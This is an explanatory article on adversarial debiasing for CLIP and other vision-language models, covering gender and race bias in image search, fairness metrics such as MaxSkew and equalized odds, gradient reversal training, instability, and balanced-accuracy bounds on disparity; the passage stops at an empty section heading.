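# Adversarial debiasing of multimodal and vision-language models

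## What problem is adversarial debiasing meant to solve?

Adversarial debiasing trains a machine-learning model so that its outputs do not depend on protected attributes, which are personal characteristics, such as gender, race or age, that should not affect a decision. Researchers first used it on text and images separately, then began applying it around 2022 to vision-language models, which handle both. These models can search photographs, label them and answer questions about them. They learn from very large numbers of captioned images, mostly from the web, so they also learn how people there tend to caption pictures of women and men.

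### How CLIP compares an image with a text

Much of the research starts from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in one common version), and the text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

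Before training, these scores mean nothing. The contrastive loss makes them meaningful. Take a batch of N pairs (CLIP used 32,768 at a time) and compute the score of every image with every caption, which gives an N × N table. The N true pairs lie on the diagonal, and all other cells are mismatches. Each row then poses a multiple-choice question, namely which caption belongs to this image, and each column poses the reverse question. With $s_{ij}$ for the score of image i and caption j, the loss is

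$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the model separates high scores from low ones. Lowering the loss pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. The only supervision is which caption came with which picture, as the textbook account in *Generative Models* (2026) stresses. Nobody tells the model what a nurse is. But if captions with the word "nurse" mostly accompany pictures of women, an image embedding that records gender makes the right caption easier to find, and training favours it.

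After training, CLIP can label images for a task it never trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one description per category, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the model picks the description with the highest score for the image. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. Image search uses the same calculation to rank many images against one text.

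A vision-language assistant, such as LLaVA or Qwen2.5-VL, takes an image and a question and writes an answer. To test CLIP and assistants on the same task, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared CLIP's scores for two captions, one for wavy hair and one for non-wavy hair, and asked the assistants a yes-or-no question. Many assistants use CLIP's image encoders, as *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) notes, and *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) locates units tied to gender, age and race inside the image encoders of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2. An association in the encoder can therefore at least reach the assistant. Tan and colleagues found that disparities, or measured differences between groups, were comparable in assistants and in vision models trained for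 one task, and that larger assistants were only weakly fairer than smaller ones.

### One search, and where its skew comes from

In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) used CLIP to search a set of face photographs, with roughly as many women as men, for "a photo of a smart person". The five top-ranked faces skewed heavily male. A face does not show how smart someone is, so one would expect about as many women as men near the top.

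Even a small difference in scores can skew the top of a ranking. Suppose the scores of women and men follow bell curves of the same width, and the men's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher. The curves overlap almost entirely, but men fill about 63% of the top tenth of the ranking. A search shows only this upper tail, where a small shift matters most.

Much of the shift seems to come from the training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people detected in a public collection of captioned web images. About 42% were men and 35% women, with the rest mixed or unclear. For over two thousand social categories, such as "sailor" and "client", they compared the share of women in images captioned with the word to how strongly CLIP models trained on the same collection associated it with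 women or men. A linear fit accounted for roughly 60–70% of the variation in the models' associations. This is a correlation across words, and the unexplained variation may come from indirect associations or from the model amplifying patterns in the data. Still, the correlation spans so many categories that the skew is hard to treat as a quirk of one search phrase.

The faces in such tests mostly come from a few datasets. FairFace has 108,501 faces labelled for gender, age and race, with roughly equal numbers from each of seven race groups. UTKFace has over 20,000 faces from two older collections and the web, labelled for the same three attributes. CelebA has about 200,000 pictures of celebrities, labelled for gender and for features such as wavy hair, but not for race.

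Berg and colleagues mistakenly describe the faces in FairFace as synthetic, the output of an image generator, and count this as a protection of privacy. In *FairFace*, the paper that introduced the dataset, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) report that they detected the faces in real photographs, most of them from a public Flickr collection, and had three crowd workers judge the race, gender and age of each. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) gives the same origin. The error invalidates the privacy argument but doesn't affect the bias measurements, which depend on the labels and not on who is pictured. Those labels record how strangers saw a face, with two genders to choose from, and not how the person identifies.

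### Portrayal, allocation and error

A skewed image search for smart people repeats a stereotype to everyone who sees the results. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes such representational harms from allocational ones, in which a group gets less of some resource or opportunity. The usual example is hiring, where a recruiter who searches for candidates contacts people near the top of the list, so a group that ranks lower hears about fewer jobs. In medicine, a model that missed malignant skin lesions more often on dark skin would delay those patients' treatment. Representational harm can lead to allocational harm if a recruiter's idea of who suits a job comes partly from image search. Most of the evidence on CLIP concerns representational harm, and Berg and colleagues state that they did not test for allocational harm.

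A second distinction is between unequal associations and unequal error rates. When Radford and colleagues, who created CLIP, had it classify the gender of people in FairFace images, it was right more than 95% of the time for every race group. Judged on that task alone, the model appears fair. They then let it choose among labels that included "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person", and it gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of the images of men and 9.8% of those of women. It also gave labels such as "animal" and "gorilla" to about 14% of the images of Black people, compared with under 8% for every other group.

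Those figures are fragile. Adding the label "child" cut the share of three- to nine-year-olds given crime-related or non-human labels from 35.0% to 4.3%. When Berg and colleagues repeated the test on a different version of CLIP, the non-human rate for Black faces was 0.2%. Such disparities depend on both the model and the list of labels, and CLIP users can write any list.

### What the fairness measures count

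An invented example shows how the usual measures can give conflicting results. A hospital has photographs of 100 women and 100 men on its staff, and 40 of the women and 60 of the men are doctors. Someone searches for "a photo of a doctor", and each of the top 100 results counts as a prediction of "doctor". Three models return the following.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women returned: doctors (of 40) + others (of 60) | 30 + 20 | 32 + 12 | 20 + 0 |
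| Men returned: doctors (of 60) + others (of 40) | 50 + 0 | 48 + 8 | 60 + 20 |
| Share returned, women / men | 50% / 50% | 44% / 56% | 20% / 80% |
| True positive rate, women / men | 75% / 83% | 80% / 80% | 50% / 100% |
| False positive rate, women / men | 33% / 0% | 20% / 20% | 0% / 50% |
| Accuracy, women / men | 70% / 90% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% |
| MaxSkew@100, desired share one half | 0 | 0.11 | 0.47 |

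Demographic parity requires a model to make each prediction at the same rate for every group. If Ŷ is the prediction, Y the truth and A the group, this means P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man). Model A passes because it returns half of each group. Models B and C fail, with gaps of 12 and 60 percentage points.

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so P(Ŷ = 1 | A, Y) must be the same for both groups among doctors, and also among non-doctors. Model B satisfies this, but Model A does not. Model A identifies a smaller share of the female doctors than of the male doctors, and it mistakes a third of the other women for doctors but none of the other men.

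The accuracy gap is the difference between the groups' accuracies, and it can hide differences in the kinds of errors a model makes. Model C has a gap of zero, yet it finds every male doctor and only half of the female ones. It also labels some men who aren't doctors as doctors, which makes its accuracy on men as low as its accuracy on women. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for the group on which the model does worst, which is 70% for model A and 80% for the other two.

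Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds because they thought demographic parity was the wrong criterion. A flawless search would return 40 women and 60 men and so fail demographic parity, while Model A passes despite selecting women less accurately. Both objections are sound when the true labels are trustworthy. When the labels reflect past discrimination, equalized odds carries that discrimination forward, and the case for demographic parity gets stronger. The argument doesn't apply to a search like "a smart person", because the photographs have no true label to condition on.

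Neither criterion guarantees a useful model. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies both. Levelling down is a less extreme version of this, in which a gap closes because results get worse for the better-off group without improving for the other.

For search results, most work on CLIP uses two measures from Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, who developed them for recruiters' searches on LinkedIn. The first is

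$$\text{MaxSkew@}k=\max_{a}\;\ln\frac{\text{share of group } a \text{ in the top } k}{\text{desired share of group } a}$$

It is 0 when every group has its desired share. In the example, men make up 56% of model B's results against a desired 50%, and ln(0.56/0.50) is 0.11. (The logarithm is the natural one. A worked example in the original paper prints ln 0.5 as −0.3, which is the base-10 value; it should be −0.69.)

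Somebody has to choose the desired share, and that choice can change which model is judged fairer. If the target is the actual make-up of the doctors, 40% women and 60% men, model A's MaxSkew rises from 0 to 0.22 and model B's falls slightly to 0.10, which makes B the fairer search.

Berg and colleagues tested one version of CLIP with neutral queries on FairFace and measured an average MaxSkew@1000 of 0.233 for gender. For a single query with a target of one half, that score would mean one gender made up 63% of the top thousand images. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar 0.218 on FairFace, 0.114 on UTKFace and 0.478 on FACET, a set of more varied photographs of people. The FACET figure needs care because men make up 76% of the dataset as Tan and colleagues used it, and even a random ranking of such a collection would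 score about 0.42 against a target of one half.

Comparing MaxSkew between attributes can also be misleading, because its maximum depends on the number of groups. With equal targets, the maximum is ln 2, or 0.69, for two gender groups and ln 7, or 1.95, for seven racial groups. Berg and colleagues report a MaxSkew of 0.549 for race and conclude that racial bias is more than twice gender bias, but the race figure is lower than the gender figure when each is taken as a fraction of its maximum.

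The second measure, NDKL (normalized discounted cumulative Kullback–Leibler divergence), takes the order of results into account. For each position i in the ranking, it compares the group shares in the top i results with the desired shares using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. NDKL is the weighted average of these values, with weight 1/log₂(i + 1), so the first position counts twice as much as the third. For four results and a target of half men and half women, the order man, man, woman, woman gives 0.45 and the order man, woman, man, woman gives 0.28, though MaxSkew@4 is 0 for both. Swapping the genders changes neither number, so NDKL measures the size of a skew but not its direction.

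### The idea of adversarial debiasing

Hardt and colleagues explain that withholding the protected attribute from a model doesn't prevent bias even with tabular data, because other features predict the attribute. In photographs, an attribute such as gender can't be deleted like a column in a table, because hair, clothes and face shape all indicate it.

Adversarial debiasing changes the model's internal representation. During training, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the protected attribute from the main model's embeddings or scores, while the main model learns to do its task and to make the adversary fail. The hope is that once the attribute cannot be predicted from the representation, decisions based on it will treat the groups alike.

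There are two reasons to doubt the value of debiasing embeddings, even before any experiment. First, Lee and colleagues note that bias in embeddings does not always carry over into a model's results on a task, so removing it may not make those results fairer. Second, some associations are correct. Berg and colleagues concede that a search for nineteenth-century dockworkers should return mostly men. Someone therefore has to decide which queries should be neutral.

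Adversarial debiasing trains a model on ordinary inputs, and its adversary is a classifier that predicts a person's gender or race. It differs from what "adversarial training" usually means in machine learning, which is training a model on manipulated inputs, such as images with tiny pixel changes that cause a classifier to err, so that the model withstands such tampering.

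## How does an adversary remove an attribute from a representation?

In most versions of adversarial debiasing, the main model has an encoder, which produces an embedding, and a task head, which uses the embedding to do the model's job, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a doctor. The adversary takes the same embedding as input. After training, the developer discards the adversary and keeps the encoder and task head.

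### The objective

Let z be the embedding and a the attribute, with 1 for men and 0 for women. The adversary outputs a probability p that a = 1, and its loss is the cross-entropy

$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\left[a\ln p+(1-a)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

The loss is close to 0 when the adversary gives the correct group a probability near 1, and 0.693 (ln 2) when the adversary gives each of the two groups a probability of one half. The loss grows without limit as the probability given to the correct group approaches 0, which causes problems.

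Training adjusts the adversary's weights, φ, to minimise this loss. It adjusts the encoder's weights, θ, and the task head's, ψ, to minimise the task loss minus λ times the adversary's loss. In one line:

$$\min_{\theta,\psi}\;\max_{\phi}\;\left[L_{\text{task}}(\theta,\psi)-\lambda L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,\phi)\right]$$

The adversary's loss has a minus sign, so maximising the bracket over φ minimises that loss. λ sets how much task performance the encoder gives up to make the attribute harder to predict, and setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. With a plus sign, the encoder would learn to make gender easier to predict.

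### One training step

With alternating updates, a step runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of examples that have both task labels and attribute labels, and compute their embeddings.
2. Hold the encoder and task head fixed, and adjust the adversary's weights to lower its loss.
3. Hold the adversary fixed. Adjust the task head to lower the task loss, and the encoder to lower the task loss minus λ times the adversary's loss.

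Each adjustment is based on a gradient, which lists how fast a loss rises as each weight increases. Backpropagation computes the gradient layer by layer, starting from the loss. In the third part of the step, the gradient of the adversary's loss passes back through the adversary and into the encoder, so the direction of the encoder's update depends on the adversary's current weights.

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, found a way to do all of this in one pass. They put a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. On the way forward it leaves the embedding unchanged, and on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ. Standard software can then minimise the plain sum of the two losses, and with step size μ the updates come out as

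$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\mu\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\phi},\qquad \psi\leftarrow\psi-\mu\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial\psi},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

Ganin and Lempitsky call the gradient reversal layer a "pseudo-function" because no actual function returns its input unchanged and has a slope of −λ. Unlike alternating updates, the layer lets all three networks update at once, each in response to the others' old weights. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) applies it to a text encoder and cites avoiding alternating steps as its advantage.

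### The step in numbers

Suppose a man's embedding has two coordinates, z = (1.0, 0.5). The adversary multiplies them by its weights, (2, 0), and adds the results to get 2. It then applies the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number into a probability. The result is a 0.881 probability that the person is a man. This prediction is correct and fairly confident, with a loss of 0.127.

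The gradient of this loss with respect to the embedding is (p − a) times the adversary's weights, or (0.881 − 1) × (2, 0) = (−0.238, 0). Ordinary training would subtract this gradient, raising the first coordinate to 1.238 and making the man easier to identify. The reversal layer flips the gradient's sign, so with λ and the step size both 1, the embedding moves to (0.762, 0.5). The adversary's probability falls to 0.821, and its loss rises to 0.197. The second coordinate doesn't change, even if it reveals gender, because the adversary's weight on it is 0.

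The adversary then takes a step of size 1 on the new embedding. Its weights become (2.136, 0.090) and its loss drops to 0.172, which reverses about a third of the earlier increase. It has also begun to use the second coordinate, so the next reversed gradient will change that coordinate too. Over many examples, the reversed gradients reach every part of the embedding that the adversary can learn to use.

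A real step changes the encoder's weights, so all embeddings shift together, and the task loss also moves them. Suppose the gradient of the task loss is (−0.3, −0.1), because higher values in both coordinates help to recognise doctors. The combined step adds (0.3, 0.1) + λ(−0.238, 0) to the original embedding. At λ = 1 the first coordinate still rises, to 1.062, and gender gets easier to read despite the adversary. The first coordinate falls only if λ is above about 1.26.

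### How the method developed

Ganin and Lempitsky were working on domain adaptation, not fairness. In domain adaptation, a model has labelled examples from one source and must work on unlabelled examples from another. Their adversary predicted which source an image came from. In one test, the labelled images were handwritten digits on a plain background, and the unlabelled ones were digits blended into colour photographs. The adversary raised accuracy on the blended digits from 57% to 81%, compared with 99% for a network trained with labels for the blended digits. The method failed to adapt from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers.

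Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied this approach to fairness by treating demographic groups as the domains. They name a fuller version of the earlier work, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), as their inspiration, and trace the idea of an adversary that measures dependence to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. A successful adversary improves accuracy on the target data in domain adaptation, but it may well lower accuracy when the goal is fairness.

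Their model predicted income from census records, with gender as the protected attribute, and hospital readmission from patient records, with race as the protected attribute. They aimed for demographic parity. They trained the model with alternating updates, but their printed pseudocode swaps θ and φ on the left-hand side of the two update lines. They also added a decoder, a network that reconstructs the input from the embedding, to keep the embedding useful for other purposes. In a separate experiment, they trained a network to erase overlaid text from photographs of faces, and they described removing gender from a face as a harder problem for future work.

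Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, applied gradient reversal to the same census task and asked what data the adversary should train on. They gave the adversary a separate stream of examples from the task head. When that stream had equal numbers of women and men, disparities shrank more and results varied less between runs, but accuracy also fell more. As few as 500 examples, 1.5% of the training data, had a clear effect, which is useful where attribute labels are expensive or people are reluctant to give them.

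Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, changed both the adversary's input and the update. Their adversary reads the model's output instead of an internal embedding. Their update for the model's weights W uses the direction

$$\nabla_W L_{\text{task}}-\text{proj}_{\nabla_W L_{\text{adv}}}\nabla_W L_{\text{task}}-\lambda\nabla_W L_{\text{adv}}$$

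where the middle term removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. The worked example shows why one might want this. There, at λ = 1, the task's pull of 0.3 on the first coordinate outweighed the adversary's push of 0.238. The projection would delete that pull entirely, and the first coordinate would fall at any positive λ.

On the census data their model came close to equalized odds, and overall accuracy dropped from 86.0% to 84.5%. Less encouragingly, the gap among high earners narrowed almost entirely because the model got worse for men. The share of high-earning men it missed rose from 36.7% to 43.5%, while the share of high-earning women it missed barely changed, from 44.9% to 44.6%. Among people on lower incomes, the false positive rate fell for men and rose for women.

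Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, went back to applying the adversary to the embedding. Their model, LAFTR, is meant for an organisation that passes its data on to companies whose aims it doesn't know. The organisation trains an encoder against the adversary, freezes it, and releases only the embeddings. Others then train classifiers on these embeddings without adding any fairness measures.

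LAFTR trains an encoder, a classifier, a decoder and an adversary with alternating updates. The decoder receives the protected attribute along with the embedding, so the encoder doesn't need to store the attribute for reconstruction. Madras and colleagues found the reconstruction goal necessary when the embeddings were meant for new tasks, because without it adversarial training removes everything the original task label doesn't require. In those experiments, they got better results by switching the classifier off while training the encoder.

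LAFTR also replaces the cross-entropy loss. It averages the adversary's absolute error |p − a| within each group and then adds the group averages, so a small group counts as much as a large one. The paper supports this choice with an example in which the embedding is a single bit and 95% of people belong to group 0. The bit is 1 for 40% of the minority and about 3% of the majority. An adversary trained with cross-entropy gives a 40% chance of minority membership when the bit is 1. That is below one half, so it classifies everyone as majority and appears to have found no difference between the groups. With the group-normalised loss, the best adversary uses the bit as its prediction and detects a gap of 0.37. The example somewhat overstates the problem, because the encoder trains on the adversary's probabilities, which do differ (3% when the bit is 0 and 40% when it is 1). But cross-entropy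 still gives the minority too little weight, which is consistent with what Beutel and colleagues saw with unbalanced data.

### What the adversary reads

An adversary can penalize a model only for information the adversary receives, so its inputs determine which fairness criterion the training aims at. In the invented hospital search, 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men are doctors, and model A returned 50 women and 50 men. If the adversary receives only whether the model returned a person, it can't predict that person's gender better than chance, so training would leave model A unchanged. It can do better if it is also given whether the person is a doctor, because every non-doctor model A returned is a woman, although women make up only 60% of all non-doctors.

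With model B, by contrast, an adversary that sees only the result can beat chance, because men make up 56% of the people returned and 44% of the rest. Once the adversary also has the true label, the result no longer helps it guess gender. Men are 60% of the doctors and 40% of the non-doctors, whether or not the model returned them, so model B satisfies equalized odds.

| The adversary reads | Criterion | Applies to | Used by |
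|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Demographic parity | Any classifier on the embedding | Edwards and Storkey; Madras and colleagues |
| Embedding and true label | Equalized odds | Any classifier on the embedding | Madras and colleagues |
| Prediction | Demographic parity | That prediction only | Zhang and colleagues |
| Prediction and true label | Equalized odds | That prediction only | Zhang and colleagues |

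The criteria in the table hold if even the best possible adversary does no better with the embedding or the prediction than without it. This condition does not establish how far an imperfect adversary can bound the remaining disparity.

Other methods use the true label differently. Beutel and colleagues train the adversary only on examples that share one true label. This targets equality of opportunity, the part of equalized odds that concerns people with that label. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) uses two adversaries, one for each true label, and weights each group's error equally. Every version needs the true label only during training. A search like "a smart person" has no true label, so demographic parity is the only one of these criteria that can apply.

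An adversary that receives only a yes-or-no prediction and the true label has just four possible inputs, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a very simple adversary is then enough, however complex the main model is. The adversary may even be unnecessary, because Madras and colleagues point out that an optimal adversary of this kind has the same effect as adding the measured disparity to the loss as a penalty, which needs no second network.

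An adversary on the embedding has much more to learn, but its debiasing also applies to classifiers trained on that embedding later. It may also remove more than the current decision requires. If a model encodes gender but never uses it to make predictions, an adversary on the prediction has nothing to correct, while an adversary on the embedding will still push the model to erase it. Recent work continues to favour the embedding. *FairITR* (2026), a method for choosing among several medical treatments for each patient, places the adversary on a hidden layer rather than on the output.

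### Why training is delicate

Zhang and colleagues call the method "hard to get right and often touchy". One difficulty is that the encoder can defeat the adversary by giving every input the same embedding, which also leaves the task head nothing to learn from. Edwards and Storkey note that this collapse fully satisfies the adversarial term of the objective, and only the task or reconstruction term penalizes it.

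The value of λ determines whether the objective favors keeping task information or removing the attribute. Suppose a useful encoder has a task loss of 0.3 and an adversary loss of 0.4, and that both labels split evenly, so that a constant embedding gives a loss of 0.693 for each. The objective is 0.3 − 0.4λ for the useful encoder and 0.693 − 0.693λ for the constant embedding, so the constant embedding scores better when λ is above 1.34. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) reports a similar problem in predicting the sentiment of tweets while hiding the writer's race. The sentiment classifier still worked at λ = 3, but at λ = 5 its accuracy stayed at 50%, which is chance. Adding adversaries had a similar effect. With five, sentiment accuracy stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten, the model could not learn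 the task at all.

Hiding an attribute unavoidably conflicts with the task to some degree when the two are correlated. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, give the example of detecting beards while hiding gender, where no encoder can do both perfectly. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, found that accuracy can fall even when the attribute is irrelevant to the task. They made a dataset of ten kinds of object, five mostly in colour and five mostly in greyscale, and used an adversary to hide whether an image was in colour. Accuracy on balanced test images fell from 88.5% to about 84%, and the embeddings of different objects overlapped. In a separate test, they trained a network only on colour images, so that it had no skew to learn, and a simple classifier could still tell colour from greyscale in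 its features 82% of the time. Features that are good for recognising objects apparently also encode whether an image is in colour, and removing that information damages them.

Developers often raise λ gradually so that the task head has useful features before the adversary's influence becomes strong. Ganin and Lempitsky raised it from 0 to 1, reaching 0.46 a tenth of the way through training and 0.85 after a quarter. Zhang and colleagues increased it with the square root of the number of steps while shrinking the step size. Without this schedule, their models got stuck during training and often ended up closer to demographic parity than to their goal of equalized odds.

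The adversary's strength relative to the encoder matters too. Edwards and Storkey note that the adversary's gradient points in an uninformative direction if the adversary is too weak and almost vanishes if it is too strong. In the worked example, an adversary with weights of (6, 0) instead of (2, 0) would assign a 99.8% probability to the person being a man. The gradient the encoder receives on the first coordinate would then shrink to a sixteenth of its size, from 0.238 to 0.015, just when the attribute is easiest to read.

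In experiments, pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy was above 90%, and the encoder's when the adversary's accuracy was below 60%, sometimes helped. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), a paper on models that outline objects in images, gives the adversary a learning rate five times the encoder's, which makes it easier for the adversary to keep up as the embeddings change. The adversary's capacity also matters, because an adversary that can only draw straight boundaries doesn't push the encoder to remove an attribute encoded along a curved one. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a stronger classifier may find what a weak adversary missed, and proposes training against a series of increasingly strong adversaries. Low adversary accuracy during training is therefore poor evidence that the attribute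 has been removed, and the proper test is whether a newly trained classifier can recover it.

The most basic flaw is that the encoder is trained to raise the adversary's loss, which can keep rising after the adversary is reduced to chance. If reversed gradient steps move the man's first coordinate to 0 while the adversary's weights stay at (2, 0), the adversary gives a probability of one half, as desired. But the gradient at this point is −1, larger in magnitude than at the start. Another step of size 1 takes the coordinate to −1, where the adversary gives a probability of 0.119 that he is a man and its loss is 2.13. If women's embeddings have moved the opposite way, gender is as easy to read as before, with the sign reversed. For this reason, Elazar and Goldberg treat accuracy below 50% as just as informative as accuracy equally far above it.

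Ganin and Lempitsky also tried an alternative to gradient reversal, in which the encoder minimises the adversary's loss with the labels swapped. This avoids the vanishing gradient that a strong adversary causes, but it has the same flaw, because the encoder's loss is lowest when the adversary predicts the wrong label with certainty. They saw no significant improvement from it.

Roy and Boddeti's remedy is to train the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's output, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities. They compare two adversaries facing three possible classes, of which the first is correct. One gives the probabilities 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50, and the other gives one third to each. The adversary's loss is practically the same in both cases, because it depends only on the probability of the correct class, but the uneven probabilities reveal more. Entropy captures the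 difference, at 1.01 for the uneven set and 1.10 for the even one. The uniform-confusion loss that Wang and colleagues tested alongside gradient reversal has the same aim. With two groups, both losses are at their best when the adversary gives each group a probability of one half, so the encoder has no incentive to push the probabilities past that point. The entropy version also lets the encoder learn from images that have no attribute label.

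Under Roy and Boddeti's formulas, the two objectives are equal when averaged over the data if the adversary is optimal. The older objective therefore doesn't have this weakness against an optimal adversary, though Roy and Boddeti suggest it does. The entropy objective helps because real adversaries lag behind the encoder, but it assumes groups of equal size. If 80% of the people in the data are men, an adversary with no information should assign "man" a probability of 80%, and pushing it towards 50% would be a mistake.

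Overshooting can also turn into a cycle. Once the men's coordinates are negative, the adversary learns a negative weight, the reversed gradient pushes the coordinates back towards positive values, and the adversary's weight changes sign again. Roy and Boddeti examined a tiny model in which each network has a single weight. With the task head switched off, the standard game circled its equilibrium without settling, while the entropy version converged. With a slightly different adversary, both converged, so cycling isn't inevitable.

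Instability makes results vary from run to run. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports that adversarial debiasing on the census data left a demographic parity gap of 16.3 ± 7.5 percentage points, and attributes the similar scatter in accuracy to the difficulty of the optimisation. The adversary was a baseline for a competing method, so weak tuning may explain part of the spread. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025) supplements adversarial training with a penalty on any difference between the two groups' average prices, because a retailer whose training failed to converge could break rules on fair pricing.

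## What would a perfect adversary guarantee?

Suppose adversarial training worked as well as possible, so that no classifier of any kind could predict gender from the embeddings above some known accuracy. That accuracy would limit how differently any decision based on the embeddings could treat women and men.

### Every decision is also a guess

Take any rule g that answers yes or no for each embedding. With CLIP, it might answer yes when an image's similarity score with "a photo of a doctor" is above 0.25. Someone who saw only the answers could use them to guess gender, with "man" for every yes and "woman" for every no. The balanced accuracy (BA) of this guess is the average of two shares, the share of men it gets right and the share of women it gets right. With a = 1 for men and a = 0 for women,

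$$\text{BA}(g)=\tfrac12\left[P(g=1\mid a=1)+P(g=0\mid a=0)\right]=\tfrac12\left[1+P(g=1\mid a=1)-P(g=1\mid a=0)\right]$$

The difference at the end is the demographic parity gap, so the gap equals 2 × BA − 1. If women get more yeses, the same formula holds with the guesses swapped. In the invented hospital search, model B returned 56% of the men and 44% of the women. Guessing "man" for everyone returned and "woman" for everyone else is right for 56% of each group, so the gap is 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12, or 12 points.

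Now let h* be the best possible classifier for predicting gender from the embedding. No rule's guess can beat it, so for every g

$$\text{gap}(g)\le 2\,\text{BA}(h^*)-1$$

If no classifier can beat 56% balanced accuracy, no decision made from the embedding can have a gap above 12 points. At 50%, which is chance, every gap is zero. The limit covers captions and tasks that nobody has thought of yet, and it holds even if a user is trying to discriminate. It can't be tightened, because h* is itself a yes-or-no rule and its gap reaches the limit.

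Madras and colleagues proved this bound in 2018 to justify LAFTR, whose group-averaged loss makes the adversary's objective an estimate of 2 × BA − 1. McNamara, Ong and Williamson had already proved it in four lines in *Provably Fair Representations* (2017). They credit the identity for a single classifier to Menon and Williamson's *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017). *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) had already linked balanced error to the legal notion of disparate impact. Madras and colleagues also gave a version of the bound for equalized odds, in which the adversary receives the true label. If no classifier exceeds 56% balanced accuracy among the doctors or among the non-doctors, the true positive and false positive rates can each differ between groups by at most 12 points.

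The bound limits the difference between rates, so it offers weak protection when a search returns few people. Suppose a search over 1,000 women and 1,000 men returns 120 men and no women. The gap is 12 points, as for model B, but MaxSkew@120 is at its maximum of 0.69 because every result is a man. This can happen if 12% of the men have embeddings that no woman has and everyone else's embeddings look alike. The best classifier would still reach only 56% accuracy.

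To limit the ratio between the selection rates, McNamara and colleagues use a stricter condition that caps how confidently any single embedding can indicate a group. If the groups are equally large and no embedding makes it more than 56% likely that the person is a man, the selection rate for women is at least 79% of the rate for men. An adversary's average accuracy does not establish that every embedding stays within this cap.

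### Why it has to be the best possible adversary

The bound is stated for the classifier h*, but developers only have an adversary they trained. If that adversary reaches 56% accuracy, at least one decision, its own guess, has a gap of 12 points. Other decisions may have larger gaps, which a better classifier would reveal. The adversary's accuracy therefore gives a minimum for the worst gap, but a guarantee needs a maximum. Madras and colleagues warn that an organisation with a weak adversary will underestimate the unfairness of what others build on its data. McNamara and colleagues add that a company interested only in accuracy may even prefer a weak test, because it makes the data look fair.

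The best possible adversary guesses, for each embedding, the group in which that embedding is more common. This requires the exact distribution of embeddings in each group. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) explain in *FARE* that this distribution is intractable to compute for neural encoders.

They restrict the encoder to a decision tree that sorts people into a fixed number of cells. Everyone in a cell gets the same representation, so finding the best adversary only takes counting. Suppose three cells hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the men and 40%, 32% and 28% of the women. The best adversary guesses "man" in the first cell and "woman" in the others. It is right for 50% of men and 60% of women, a balanced accuracy of 55%, so no decision based only on the cells can have a gap between men and women above 10 points. With real data, confidence intervals on the counts give a limit that holds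 with high probability.

An image search would probably work badly if it could distinguish only a limited number of cells. So for an encoder like CLIP's, the bound explains why adversarial training might help but doesn't certify any particular model.

### What the guarantee leaves open

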